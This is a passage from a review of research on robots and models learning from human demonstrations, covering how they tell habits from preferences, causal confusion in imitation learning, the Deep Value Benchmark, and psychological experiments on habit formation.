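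On a simulated hopping robot with two imperfect strategies, the learned task reward had a correlation of 0.949 with the true reward, compared with 0.551 for Multi-Style Reward Distillation. A robot trained on the learned reward scored 1,692, while the demonstrations averaged 1,393. On a simulated running robot, the score rose from 1,208 to 3,540. Removing the penalty on the strategy rewards raised the hopping robot's task score to 1,785 but lowered its scores for the two separate strategies.

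In a small test with human data, experimenters used a keyboard to control a simulated arm that moved a kettle to a burner, either by pushing the kettle's body or by holding its handle. The score was the negative of the kettle's distance from its goal, added up over time, so scores closer to zero are better. The demonstrations scored −123 and −174, and the robot that followed the learned task reward scored −106.

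*Learning From Diverse Experts* instead uses multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning, in which a reward has several components. The paper infers such a reward for each expert and penalises differences between these rewards, which it calls encouraging "reward consensus". It attributes the remaining differences in behaviour to the experts' preferences, and uses a separate network to predict those preferences for recordings without labels. This kind of model doesn't distinguish habit from preference, so if Ana follows the 10 cm line without caring about it, the model has to treat the line as something she prefers.

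### Using differences between people to find new variations

If several people do a task successfully in different ways, the ways in between may work too. *Generalized Behavior Learning from Diverse Demonstrations* (Sreeramdass, Paleja and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a four-legged robot that has to run at 2 or 4 metres per second after training on demonstrations at 1 and 3. The paper's method, Guided Strategy Discovery, gives each variation a numerical code. Its estimate of where demonstrators go has two parts, a common one that marks regions relevant to the task and one that depends on the code. The method lets the code change substantially only in the relevant regions, so the robot explores new ways of doing the task rather than unrelated behaviour.

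Sreeramdass and colleagues tested this with scripted experts who differed in one respect per task: the speed of a running robot, the place where an arm put an object, or the distance at which a car began to overtake. They divided each range into five intervals and withheld some. The method's error in reproducing the missing variations was 18.3% lower than the next best method's when the withheld intervals lay between the demonstrated ones, and 24.6% lower when they lay outside them. In simulated table tennis, the method also learned from one expert's push and lob strokes, and it achieved a high rate of successful hits and the widest variety of ball heights.

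This applies the usual inference from variation to freedom across people instead of within one person. It suits features such as running speed, where any value between two good ones is also good. It can fail for the cup, because there might be a vase between Ana's line and Ben's. Extrapolation is also risky, because a robot given laptop distances of 15 and 20 cm might generate one of 5 cm, which no demonstrator had shown to be acceptable.

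### Whether the strategy part is a habit or a preference

The experiments by Chen, Xue, Sreeramdass and their colleagues do not test whether people care about the strategies they use. Xue and colleagues describe demonstrators as having varying "preferences or habits", without separating the two.

In most of the simulations, the researchers created the strategies by adding a reward for behaving differently from the other strategies. Every strategy was therefore a preference by construction, so these simulations can't show whether a method can tell preferences from habits. The human recordings can't show this either, because the variation came from the experiments' design. Chen and colleagues assigned the table tennis strokes and had every participant perform all of them, so playing a slice revealed neither a habit nor a preference. In the kettle task, the two ways of moving the kettle were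 also part of the design.

The methods can still separate one person's way of doing a task from what the robot learns about the task itself, and can reproduce that person's way on request. A cautious robot could copy a person's whole strategy, and would need to distinguish the person's habits from their preferences only when it could no longer follow all of it.

### Practice and consistency

How people demonstrate a task also affects what a learner can infer. Calinon and colleagues' expert explored the variation the task allowed, but ordinary teachers may not, because they don't think of it or are too busy trying to control the robot. *Consistency Matters* (Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues, 2024) measured how ordinary teachers demonstrate, in two studies where participants guided a robot arm by hand.

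In one study, 24 people moved the arm around a cardboard box to press nine buttons, three times on each of two days. In the other, 30 people picked up a bottle from four positions and moved it under an obstacle without letting the liquid inside slosh too high. They gave four demonstrations from each position, practised, and then gave four more from each.

The researchers calculated up to ten measures for each demonstration, including path length, joint effort and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). They then found the range of each measure within each set of demonstrations, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the sets into two groups, which they labelled consistent and inconsistent. They trained a robot on each set using a task-parameterised Gaussian mixture model, the kind with several reference frames that Calinon described, so this directly tests how such learners respond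 to spread in the demonstrations.

| | Consistent sets | Inconsistent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons, demonstrated positions | 76% | 24% |
| Buttons, new positions | 63% | 22% |
| Bottle, demonstrated positions | 79% | 25% |
| Bottle, new positions | 81% | 49% |

Practice made people more consistent in both studies, especially in jerk and in how much they turned the robot's hand along the way. It also improved the robot's performance. With the buttons, the robot's average success score rose from 52% after the first set of demonstrations to 85% after the sixth.

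These are large differences, but inconsistency may not have caused all of them. The inconsistent sets also contained longer and jerkier paths. Some participants at first pushed the robot's shoulder to its limit to get round the box and later found a smoother route. A robot that learned from their early attempts had worse examples as well as more varied ones.

The results also don't show what would happen if a skilled teacher varied their movements on purpose. The researchers asked participants to demonstrate naturally, and in the bottle study also smoothly, but didn't ask them to explore. The researchers also supplied some of the variety themselves by choosing the nine buttons and the four bottle positions, which probably explains how consistent teachers could produce robots that coped with new positions.

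Demonstrations can vary somewhat without changing these measures. Two mirror-image routes around opposite sides of an obstacle have the same length, curvature and jerk of the hand. A teacher who alternated between them could score as consistent while showing the robot that either side is acceptable. If the teacher always took the same route, the demonstrations would not show that the choice of side is incidental.

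### How much variety helps

Researchers have also studied variety as a property of whole datasets. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023), Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh argued that quality depends on how far the learner's actions diverge from the expert's and how much the results of the same action vary in the same state. Neither is simply a count of the different situations a dataset covers.

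Luo, Liu and colleagues, in *Geometric Entropy*, look specifically at the shapes of paths. They take the part of each recording in which the robot's hand moves freely towards a target, then shift, rotate and rescale it so that only its shape remains. Their measure is

geometric entropy = ln(effective number of directions of variation) + ln(total variance).

The effective number is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 2 if it is spread evenly over two. With a total variance of 4, the measure would be 1.39 in the first case and 2.08 in the second.

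The researchers controlled variety by scripting demonstrations in which a simulated arm passed through a waypoint on a circle around the target. A wider circle produced more varied approaches. They trained an imitation learner from scratch on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of stacking cubes and of inserting a peg into a hole. Success rose with variety at first and then fell. A robot trained with too little variety could not recover when it started somewhere unfamiliar. When there was too much, the training data contained several movements for the same situation, and the robot sometimes blended them into one that did not work. The best amount of variety was lower when there were more demonstrations.

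The inverted U appeared in only half of Luo and colleagues' comparisons, although they call it consistent. On a real arm, with 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety, it appeared for stacking cubes, but for placing a toy in a basket and opening a drawer, success only declined as variety increased. Success also only declined when they trained a large model that had already learned from other robot data. They explain the exceptions by "task mastery", meaning that a learner that can already do most of the task gains little from variety and can still be confused by it. This is plausible, but it would be more convincing if they had used their suggested estimate of mastery, the success rate on uniform demonstrations, to predict where the peak would fall in a new task.

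In one scripted case, much like a shared habit, every demonstration took the same long detour. Geometric entropy was 2.997, barely above the 2.901 for nearly straight approaches and well below the 3.667 for equally long detours in all directions. By this measure, a pointless detour therefore counts as clean data if everybody takes it. The measure also doesn't account for who made each recording, so it can't distinguish one person who varies from several people who each move in a fixed way.

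### What selecting for consistency removes

These findings are a reason to keep the most consistent demonstrations and discard the others. Sakr and colleagues recommend this, citing work by Mandlekar and colleagues in which robots learned better from one skilled person than from a larger dataset from several people of mixed skill. Genua and colleagues' robots also succeeded more often after training on the demonstrations that best fitted the learned constraints.

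But selecting recordings for low spread makes their spread useless as evidence of what matters. If a researcher keeps only Ana's trips in the example with three people, the variance of sideways position falls from 19.5 to 1, so a robot that weights features by their precision will keep to her line almost 20 times as strictly. The researcher also loses the recordings that showed other lines would work and the only sign that anybody cared about the laptop.

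Selecting demonstrations can make a feature look constrained when no demonstrator was controlling it. Nobody in the example controls height. If the researcher keeps only the three trips with the most similar heights, such as 12, 12 and 14 cm, the variance falls from 15 to 1.3. Height then looks almost as steady as tilt, whose variance over all nine trips is 1.

The robot might still score well in tests, since most tests count successes under conditions similar to training. The loss would appear if someone put a vase on Ana's line or the robot started working for Chloe.

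Researchers can avoid part of this conflict by using all the competent demonstrations, labelled by person, to estimate which features are free to vary, and then training the robot's movements on a consistent subset. They could also vary the positions of objects between recordings, as Sakr and colleagues did, while each teacher keeps to a familiar technique. Clumsy recordings would still need to go, since variation caused by struggling with the robot's shoulder is weak evidence of what the task allows. None of this would expose the café workers' habit with the handle, because everyone pointed it the same way in every recording.

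## Tests that separate features which always occurred together

Recordings can also mislead a learner when two features always occur together. If a bowl stood beside the cup in every recording, a robot that reaches for the cup might be finding it by looking for the bowl. To study this problem, researchers deliberately train a system on examples in which an essential feature always occurs with an incidental one, then separate the two and see which one the system follows.

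Most of these tests concern the circumstances a movement depends on, such as the cup's position or the table's colour, rather than properties of the movement itself.

### Why more demonstrations may not help

Suppose a person reaches for a cup many times, and a bowl always stands 15 cm to the cup's left. Let c and b be the positions of the cup and the bowl, in centimetres from the left end of the table. The hand always ends at c. Since b + 15 − c is zero in every demonstration, the rule

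hand position = c + k(b + 15 − c)

fits all of them perfectly, whatever the value of k.

| Rule the robot has learned | Cup at 40, bowl at 25 (as in training) | Cup at 40, bowl at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the cup (k = 0) | 40 | 40 |
| Follow the bowl (k = 1) | 40 | 20 |
| Follow both equally (k = ½) | 40 | 30 |

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version of this argument for linear rules. No number of further demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place would determine k, but a single demonstration with the bowl somewhere else would, if the person made no errors. A feature that never changes causes the same problem. If a vase stood at 60 cm every time, the robot could add any multiple of (vase position − 60) to its rule without affecting the fit.

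Strictly, the argument applies only when the two positions are perfectly correlated. With a correlation of 0.99, enough demonstrations would determine k, but the robot would need about 50 times as many to learn the weight on the cup's position as precisely as it could if the bowl's position were uncorrelated with the cup's.

Moving the vase between demonstrations resolved this kind of ambiguity for reference frames. If nobody can collect new demonstrations, which feature the learner treats as essential depends on its design or on information from outside the recordings.

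### The brake light

A learner shows causal confusion when it mistakes something that merely accompanies a person's actions for their cause. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with a car that learns to drive by behaviour cloning. Its camera images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The car learns to brake when the light is on.

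This rule would fit recorded data very well. Suppose the driver brakes for 50 video frames at each stop, and the light appears one frame after braking begins and goes out one frame after it ends. The rule then disagrees with the driver on only two frames per stop. But when the car drives itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never brakes. Covering the dashboard would improve the driving, even though it removes information.

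Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the mistake, because the light accompanies braking there too. De Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained two versions of a driving system in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The version that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When it drove, it covered about half the distance the other version did and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38 for the other. Causal confusion would produce this result, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it was the cause.

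De Haan and colleagues therefore deliberately added a misleading input to two simulated control tasks and three Atari games, using computer-generated demonstrations. One learner received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small symbol on the screen. The other received random noise instead or, in the games, the unaltered image. Both learned to predict the demonstrations almost perfectly, but the learner with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the other, or never did.

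### Finding the cause by intervening

Their remedy has two stages. Each of the n inputs may or may not influence the demonstrator, so there are 2ⁿ possible explanations of the demonstrator's behavior. In the first stage, the researchers train one neural network to act under any of these explanations. At each training step, they hide a random set of inputs and give the network the rest, along with a record of which inputs are hidden.

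The system then intervenes to find the right set of inputs. One version runs the network with various inputs hidden, records the total score of each run, and uses linear regression to estimate how much each input helps or harms the score. The other version finds situations where the candidate explanations disagree most and asks the expert what to do there.

On the two control tasks, both versions identified the true causes. Running the candidates recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. A standard adversarial method needed about 1,500 on the one task where the researchers could compare them. Running the candidates also worked well on the Atari games, but asking the expert did not. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for the score.

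The two versions would also treat habits differently. Suppose a driver still slows down at a junction where the stop sign disappeared years ago. If the robot asked what to do there, the driver would probably tell it to slow down, so the junction would count as a true cause of the driver's actions. Running the candidates could show that slowing down gains nothing, but only because somebody has supplied a score. If the score left out something the driver cared about, such as a passenger's comfort, the robot would discard that too.

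The remedy also needs each input to describe a single quantity. When the researchers mixed several quantities into each input of one control task, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

Later methods relax some of these requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses learners that copy the previous action, and needs only recordings. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting state to find the confusing inputs, without a score or an expert to question. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked while they demonstrated.

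### Changing one aspect of the scene at a time

A robot that fails in a new room may have relied on the wall colour, the furniture or the lighting, and a single test would not show which. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built a set of tests that change these things separately. A simulated robot with a gripper pushes coloured blocks around a flat workspace. All the human demonstrations of a task start from exactly the same arrangement, and each test then changes one aspect of it:

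- Jitter shifts the robot and objects by up to 5% of the possible range. A robot that fails here has probably memorised a sequence of movements.
- Layout places everything at random.
- Colour and Shape change the blocks' appearance.
- CountPlus changes the number of blocks, along with their shapes, colours and positions.
- Dynamics slightly changes the friction and the strength of the motors.

A final test combines all the changes that apply to the task.

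The correct response to a change depends on the task. Colour is incidental when the robot has to push a block into the opposite corner, but essential when it has to push every block that matches a coloured region into that region. A robot that always ignored colour would pass the Colour test on the first task and fail it on the second, so a general rule about which features matter isn't enough.

Toyer and colleagues found that existing methods overfitted strongly to the demonstrated scene and had particular trouble when objects moved a long way or changed colour. Standard remedies, such as training on slightly shifted and recoloured images, taught robots to ignore small visual changes but not to cope with new scenes that required substantially different behaviour.

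The starting arrangement never varied, so the robots could not have learned which parts of it mattered by comparing demonstrations. Toyer and colleagues chose arrangements that should let a human observer work out the goal. People would do so using what they already know about likely goals. A robot that failed may have learned a different rule that fitted the demonstrations equally well.

### Letting people mark what matters

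In Dai and colleagues' method, CIVIL, the teacher supplies the missing information. Before demonstrating, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, and the robot's camera tracks their positions. While demonstrating, the teacher says what they are doing or looking at, for example "pick up the cup".

Training has two phases:

1. The system finds the marked or mentioned objects in each image and blacks out everything else. One part of a neural network learns to extract features from these masked images, including the marker positions, and another learns to turn the features into the teacher's actions.
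2. A further network learns to extract the same features from the complete images, with the markers digitally painted out. The robot can then work without markers or instructions.

The researchers tested CIVIL on a real arm with accidental-looking cues that they had planted in the training scenes.

| Task | What the action should depend on | What accompanied it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | The food in the pan | A tomato can with vegetables, a sauce bottle with meat |
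| Press a red button | The button's position | A yellow cup behind the button |
| Pick up a cup | The cup's position | A bowl in front of the cup |
| Pull a bowl to the centre | The bowl's position | A plastic aubergine inside it and a carrot in front |

After 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, the researchers broke these associations. CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than a method given images of the relevant objects and a method given language instructions. The cooking task is the cleanest comparison because the pan stayed in the same place. In the other three tasks, the target could also appear in new positions, so the robot might have failed because it had trouble reaching an unfamiliar place rather than because it relied on the wrong object. The method given object images succeeded less than 15% of the time, partly because it often lost track of the objects while the robot was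 moving.

CIVIL's advantage in simulation also has more than one possible explanation. The robot learned to pick up a block from the left and right sides of a table, then had to pick it up from the centre. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded at the centre, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position, and most of the other methods had not. These images of the block in new places may have helped CIVIL as much as the information that the block mattered.

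In a user study, ten people taught the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes with markers and speech and five minutes without. They gave about nine demonstrations with markers and speech and eleven without. The researchers pooled everyone's data and trained on about seven minutes of it from each condition. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for behaviour cloning.

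This suggests that a few seconds of explanation can help more than extra demonstrations. The study does not isolate causal confusion, though, because the other objects on the table were already in random positions during training. Part of CIVIL's gain also came from more reliably grasping the cup, which always started in the same place. Behaviour cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, and CIVIL in 15%. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before, so complete beginners might place the markers less well.

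A teacher can mark an object to show the robot what to look at, but the robot still copies how the teacher moves. If the person carrying coffee marked the cup and the coffee machine, CIVIL could learn to ignore everything else on the table and still follow the 10 cm line.

### Learning which circumstances affect the person's actions

In *TransMASK*, Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026) try to find the relevant inputs without asking the teacher for anything more. They assume that the robot's description of the scene consists of separate variables, only some of which influence the expert, so the expert's action stays the same if only an irrelevant variable changes.

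The Jacobian of the expert's policy expresses this idea mathematically. It is a matrix of rates of change, with a row for each part of the action and a column for each variable in the scene. If the expert moves the hand 1 cm for every centimetre the cup moves, the entry for hand and cup position is 1. If the colour of the table never affects the expert's actions, every entry in the colour column is zero.

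The robot doesn't know the expert's Jacobian, so TransMASK learns a matrix M, the mask, along with the robot's policy π. The policy sees the masked scene Ms instead of the full scene s, and training minimises the usual imitation error

½‖π(Ms) − a‖²,

where a is the expert's action. Variables that help predict the action tend to gain weight in the mask. The method also fixes the overall size of each row of M, so variables compete and a gain for one reduces the share of the others. This competition might suppress even a feature that never varied, such as the texture of the only table in the recordings.

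Training cannot separate two variables that always move together. In a simplified linear version, let x and y be the distances of the cup and the bowl from their average positions, and suppose the robot predicts the hand's position as m₁x + m₂y. If the bowl moves independently of the cup, relying on the bowl only adds error, so training shrinks m₂ to zero. If the bowl always moves with the cup, x and y are equal, so every training step changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start equal will both end at ½. This is the k = ½ rule in the first table, and it misses the cup by 10 cm when the bowl is 20 cm out of place.

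Parekh and colleagues therefore say that the useful signal comes from irrelevant variables changing while the expert's action stays the same. In another version of the paper, they go further and claim that the size of the Jacobian can stand in for causal relevance. The linear example shows that this claim does not always hold. After training with the bowl beside the cup, the robot's Jacobian gives both objects the same weight, although only the cup influenced the expert.

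The paper reports that the masks rejected known distractions, such as the background colour and the positions of irrelevant objects. The size of the benefit is less clear, because the abstract gives an improvement of at least 30% over other methods in unfamiliar environments, while the introduction gives about 9% higher success when the environment changes.

Even a perfect mask would show only what the expert responded to. The person who carried coffee past the laptop cared about it but neglected it. Moving the laptop a little between trips would not have changed the person's path, so the mask would have removed the laptop from the robot's view.

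### A value tied to a style

Language models face a similar ambiguity when they learn about a user from past choices. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, these doctors all practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values making informed decisions, or that the patient likes family doctors.

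The benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences by pairing a value, such as avoiding harm, with a surface style, such as giving frequent updates. The researchers took 11 values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. A language model proposed pairs of opposite styles, and the researchers kept 20 pairs that crowdworkers rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable.

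The model reads a series of choices between two AI assistants, in which one user always picks the same combination of features. The researchers then swap the assistants' styles, and the model has to predict the user's choice.

| | One assistant | The other assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Examples (the user always picks the first) | Avoids harm, gives frequent updates | Corrects past errors, gives updates only when needed |
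| Test | Avoids harm, gives updates only when needed | Corrects past errors, gives frequent updates |

The score is the proportion of tests in which the model predicts that the user will follow the value. A model that guessed would score 0.5, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers randomised the order. A model that always predicted that the user would follow the style would score zero.

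Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 0.30 over about 105,000 answers. Every model scored significantly below chance, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the models had learned something from the examples, but they usually applied the style. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Scores also depended on the value, and on tradition the models scored 0.51, which is about chance.

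Adding examples made almost no difference to the average, which was 0.31 with the fewest examples, about five, and 0.30 with either 20 or 40. This would be expected if the examples fit both explanations equally well, because more of them would not shift the model's initial bias.

In a smaller follow-up, telling models to rely on the user's underlying values raised the average only slightly, to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, and Ashkinaze and colleagues observed that the written reasoning often mentioned the surface styles.

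### What the people and the labelled tests show

Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could recognise the values in the descriptions. In one experiment, 20 people learned which of two values a user preferred and predicted which assistant the user would choose. They picked the assistant with that value in 91% of cases. In another, 21 people learned which combination of value and style each assistant represented and matched the combinations to the descriptions with 98% accuracy. Language models scored 95% and 99% on the same two tasks.

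Models do well when they are told which value lies behind a user's choices, so Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models have trouble inferring the value from the choices themselves. This is plausible, but the tasks that named the value were also easier because they included no history of choices favouring a style and did not swap the styles. A model might recognise both the value and the style in the user's choices and judge the style to be the better guide. Naming the value in the full test, with its examples and swapped styles, would help distinguish these explanations.

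None of the experiments gave people the main test, so they don't show that people would follow the value. Someone who has chosen frequent updates 40 times may also simply want frequent updates, and nothing in the examples contradicts this. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores.

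Scores hardly changed between five examples and 40, which is evidence against one good reason a model could have for favouring the style. Styles are easier to see than values, so people may follow them more consistently. Suppose that someone guided by a value would pick the matching assistant 91% of the time, as the crowdworkers did, while someone guided by a style would always pick it. Twenty consistent choices would then favour the style by nearly 7 to 1, and forty by more than 40 to 1. A model that reasoned this way should therefore have scored much lower with 40 examples than with five.

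The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, so the average of 0.30 does not measure current systems. The researchers published their dataset so that others can test later models.

### From examples in a prompt to training

The benchmark tests inference in context, meaning the model sees the user's choices in its prompt and its weights do not change. The scores measure which explanation an already trained model favours when the evidence is balanced, not what a model would learn from training on such choices. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave open whether training could teach models to follow the value, and how this would affect their other behaviour.

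The perfect link between value and style is also a worst case, as they point out. In a large collection of real choices, some people would presumably accept a style they dislike for the sake of a value, and those choices would help a learner separate the two.

Evidence from robotics suggests that a large amount of data is not enough to prevent causal confusion. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learner inferred a reward from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Causal confusion occurred even with many comparisons. Data from people who were trying to teach made learning more efficient, but every method of collecting preferences remained prone to causal confusion.

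## Evidence from interrupted habits

Researchers changed the scene in front of the machine to separate two features that had always occurred together. They can also change the person's circumstances by removing either the reason for a consistent action or its usual setting. Suppose someone began carrying coffee along the 10 cm line to avoid a lamp. If they keep to the line after the lamp is gone, habit may explain their consistency, since they no longer have a lamp to avoid.

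### Making a reward worthless

The standard laboratory test for a habit is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how it works:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The researchers make the pellets worthless to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it feel sick after eating them.
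3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

Withholding the pellets in the last stage stops the rat from learning anything new. It can press less only if it knows that the lever produces pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them. Rats press less after moderate training, but after long training they keep pressing, which researchers call a habit.

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in people. Their 31 participants spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips, and then ate as much as they wanted of one of the snacks. Those who had trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they had just had enough of.

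De Wit and colleagues failed in five experiments to produce habits through longer training. In two experiments, people pressed a pedal to avoid a shock or a loud noise, until the researchers disconnected one of the electrodes or removed one of the earphones. In another experiment, people earned coins, some of which became worthless in a "stock market crash". The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure in New York and Amsterdam.

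| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor for "no effect of training" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 | 1.8 |
| Avoid a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 | 0.7 |
| Earn coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 | 4.0 |
| Earn snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 | 4.0 |
| Earn snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 | 3.7 |

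A Bayes factor of 4 means the results are four times as probable if training length did not affect how people responded to the devaluation as they are if it did. The first two experiments are therefore inconclusive, and the other three give moderate evidence against an effect. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials differed from the group with four, but the group with 96 did not, which is hard to explain if habits grow with practice.

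Most people adjusted easily. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. But some people kept pressing for worthless outcomes in every experiment, especially in the two with snacks. These people may have had habits that did not depend on how long they had trained.

De Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures. Three days may be too short, since people in one diary study took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range of 18 to 254. Tricomi's participants also worked inside a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to think about what they were doing. Finally, the test measures only the balance between habit and control. Someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or weak control over it, and a healthy adult could form a habit in the experiment but override it.

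Later experiments have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) trained people through a game on their phones instead of in the laboratory, and found that longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But those who engaged most with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had trained more and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses within about an hour, but had to exclude roughly half the participants in one experiment and 30% in another. Nobody has yet checked whether its measure matches people's habits in daily life.

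*The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) argues that researchers mistake goal-directed actions for habits when they have not made the outcome worthless enough. Someone who has eaten a bowl of M&Ms may press for more because they would like some later. Similarly, if the person with the coffee keeps to the line after the lamp has gone, a learner could mistake this for a habit when the person has a second reason, such as a draught from the window.

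### Habits that appear when people hurry

If people form habits but override them, the habits should show when people have no time to override them. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by changing the correct response instead of the value of the reward. People learned which of four responses went with each of four pictures, and practised for a single session, four days or twenty days. The researchers then swapped the correct responses for two of the pictures. They controlled how long people had to think by having everyone respond in time with the last of four tones and showing the picture either well before that tone or just before it.

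People who had practised for longer gave the old, now incorrect response more often, but only when they had little time to prepare. Several groups have since replicated the finding that habits appear at short preparation times. These results support the idea that people in earlier experiments had formed habits but suppressed them.

Time pressure does not affect every test the same way, though. De Wit and colleagues' participants in Amsterdam also did a fast version of the snack task, with each picture shown for only 0.8 seconds. Over 27 showings of each picture, they pressed an average of 22 times for the snack they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. Three days of training made no difference.

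*Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of test directly. Over six days and 1,440 trials, participants practised choosing whether a character called Sam should phone or cycle to each of four organisations. Working for an organisation let Sam either meet people or spend time in nature. In the test, participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

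For 28 participants, two of the organisations now wanted to be contacted the other way. As Hardwick's results would suggest, these participants made fewer old responses when they had more time. For the other 29, Sam had become bored with either people or nature, so they had to stop responding to the organisations that offered it. These participants made *more* of the old responses when they had more time, the opposite of what one would expect if habits act fast and goals take effect later.

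One possible explanation is that the correct response after devaluation was to do nothing, so people who were caught unprepared and did nothing got it right by accident. Either way, the experiment shows that "the habit" a researcher finds depends on whether the person has to stop an action or replace it with another.

The same could be true of demonstrations. When somebody moves the vase, the person with the cup has to replace one path with another, as in Hardwick's test. They might show more of their habit if the vase is moved just before they reach it than if it is moved a minute earlier. A learner's estimate of how much of the path's precision came from habit would then depend on how much warning the person had.

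### What makes a habit stronger

Theories of habit differ on whether rewards strengthen a habit or repetition alone is enough. The answer affects what a learner can infer from a habit about the person's past wants.

An influential approach borrows model-free learning from computer science. A person keeps a running estimate Q of how well each action has worked in a situation, and updates it after each attempt:

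new Q = Q + α(reward − Q),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The estimate records that an action has paid off, but not what it produced. A person relying on it would therefore go on pressing for M&Ms after eating too many, until new experience changed the estimate.

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019 that habits contain no record of value at all. In their account, the strength H of the habit of taking an action changes each time the person acts in that situation:

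new H = H + α(chosen − H),

where "chosen" is 1 if the person took that action and 0 if they took another. A separate, goal-directed process considers what each action would achieve, and both processes influence what the person does. Someone might first take an action because it serves a goal, and by repeating it build up a habit that outlasts the goal.

Suppose roadworks force someone to walk to work by the left-hand street on three mornings out of four and by the right-hand street on the fourth. Both routes give a reward of 1. After many mornings, Q is close to 1 for both streets, so based on Q alone, the person should have no preference once the roadworks end. But H is about 0.75 for the left-hand street and 0.25 for the right-hand one, so on Miller and colleagues' account the person will tend to turn left. Use-dependent learning in arm movements fits this account, because people's reaches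 shift towards directions in which a machine has guided them.

De Wit and colleagues describe three studies in which people's reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how they responded to devaluation. In the phone experiment, an exploratory analysis even linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour. These results make it unlikely that habits are simply stored values, but they don't show that repetition alone is enough to form them, since rewards might strengthen habits in a way that the model-free formula does not capture.

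On a value-based theory, a lasting habit is at least evidence that the action once worked well for the person. If Miller and colleagues are right, the habit shows only that the person did the action often. They probably had a reason at first, but it may have been something like the roadworks, unrelated to what they liked.

Researchers also disagree about how habits and goals interact. According to *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019), most see them as competitors. On this view, a goal controls an action at first, but the action's link to the surrounding cues grows stronger until the cues take over. The alternative is that habits and goals collaborate, with a person deliberately choosing a goal and then carrying out a familiar sequence of steps. In an experiment by Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023), *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time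 pressure*, people learned a sequence of responses by repetition and sometimes had to depart from it to choose the response most likely to earn a reward.

If habits work as sequences, someone can be flexible about a goal and inflexible about the steps. A person who stops making coffee because the guests want tea has responded to devaluation of the goal. The next time they make coffee, they may still turn the cup handle to the right out of habit. A robot that tests whether a person's whole task is goal-directed would therefore learn little about any single feature of how they do it.

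### Stale popcorn and a strike on the Underground

Outside the laboratory, habits have had years to form. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which researchers gave people stale popcorn. In a cinema, those with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit made no difference. The habit persisted even though the popcorn was stale, but only in its usual setting, so a robot that had watched these people only in cinemas would have greatly overestimated how much they liked popcorn.

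*The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) uses a 48-hour strike on the London Underground in February 2014 as a similar test. The strike closed many stations and forced thousands of commuters to find other routes. If they had all already been using the route they liked best, they should have returned to it when the stations reopened.

In a 2015 working paper, Larcom and colleagues used electronic travel card records to identify 18,113 people who travelled between 7 and 10 a.m. on every normal working day in a four-week period and on at least one day of the strike. They report that 171 of the 270 stations closed for at least part of the strike.

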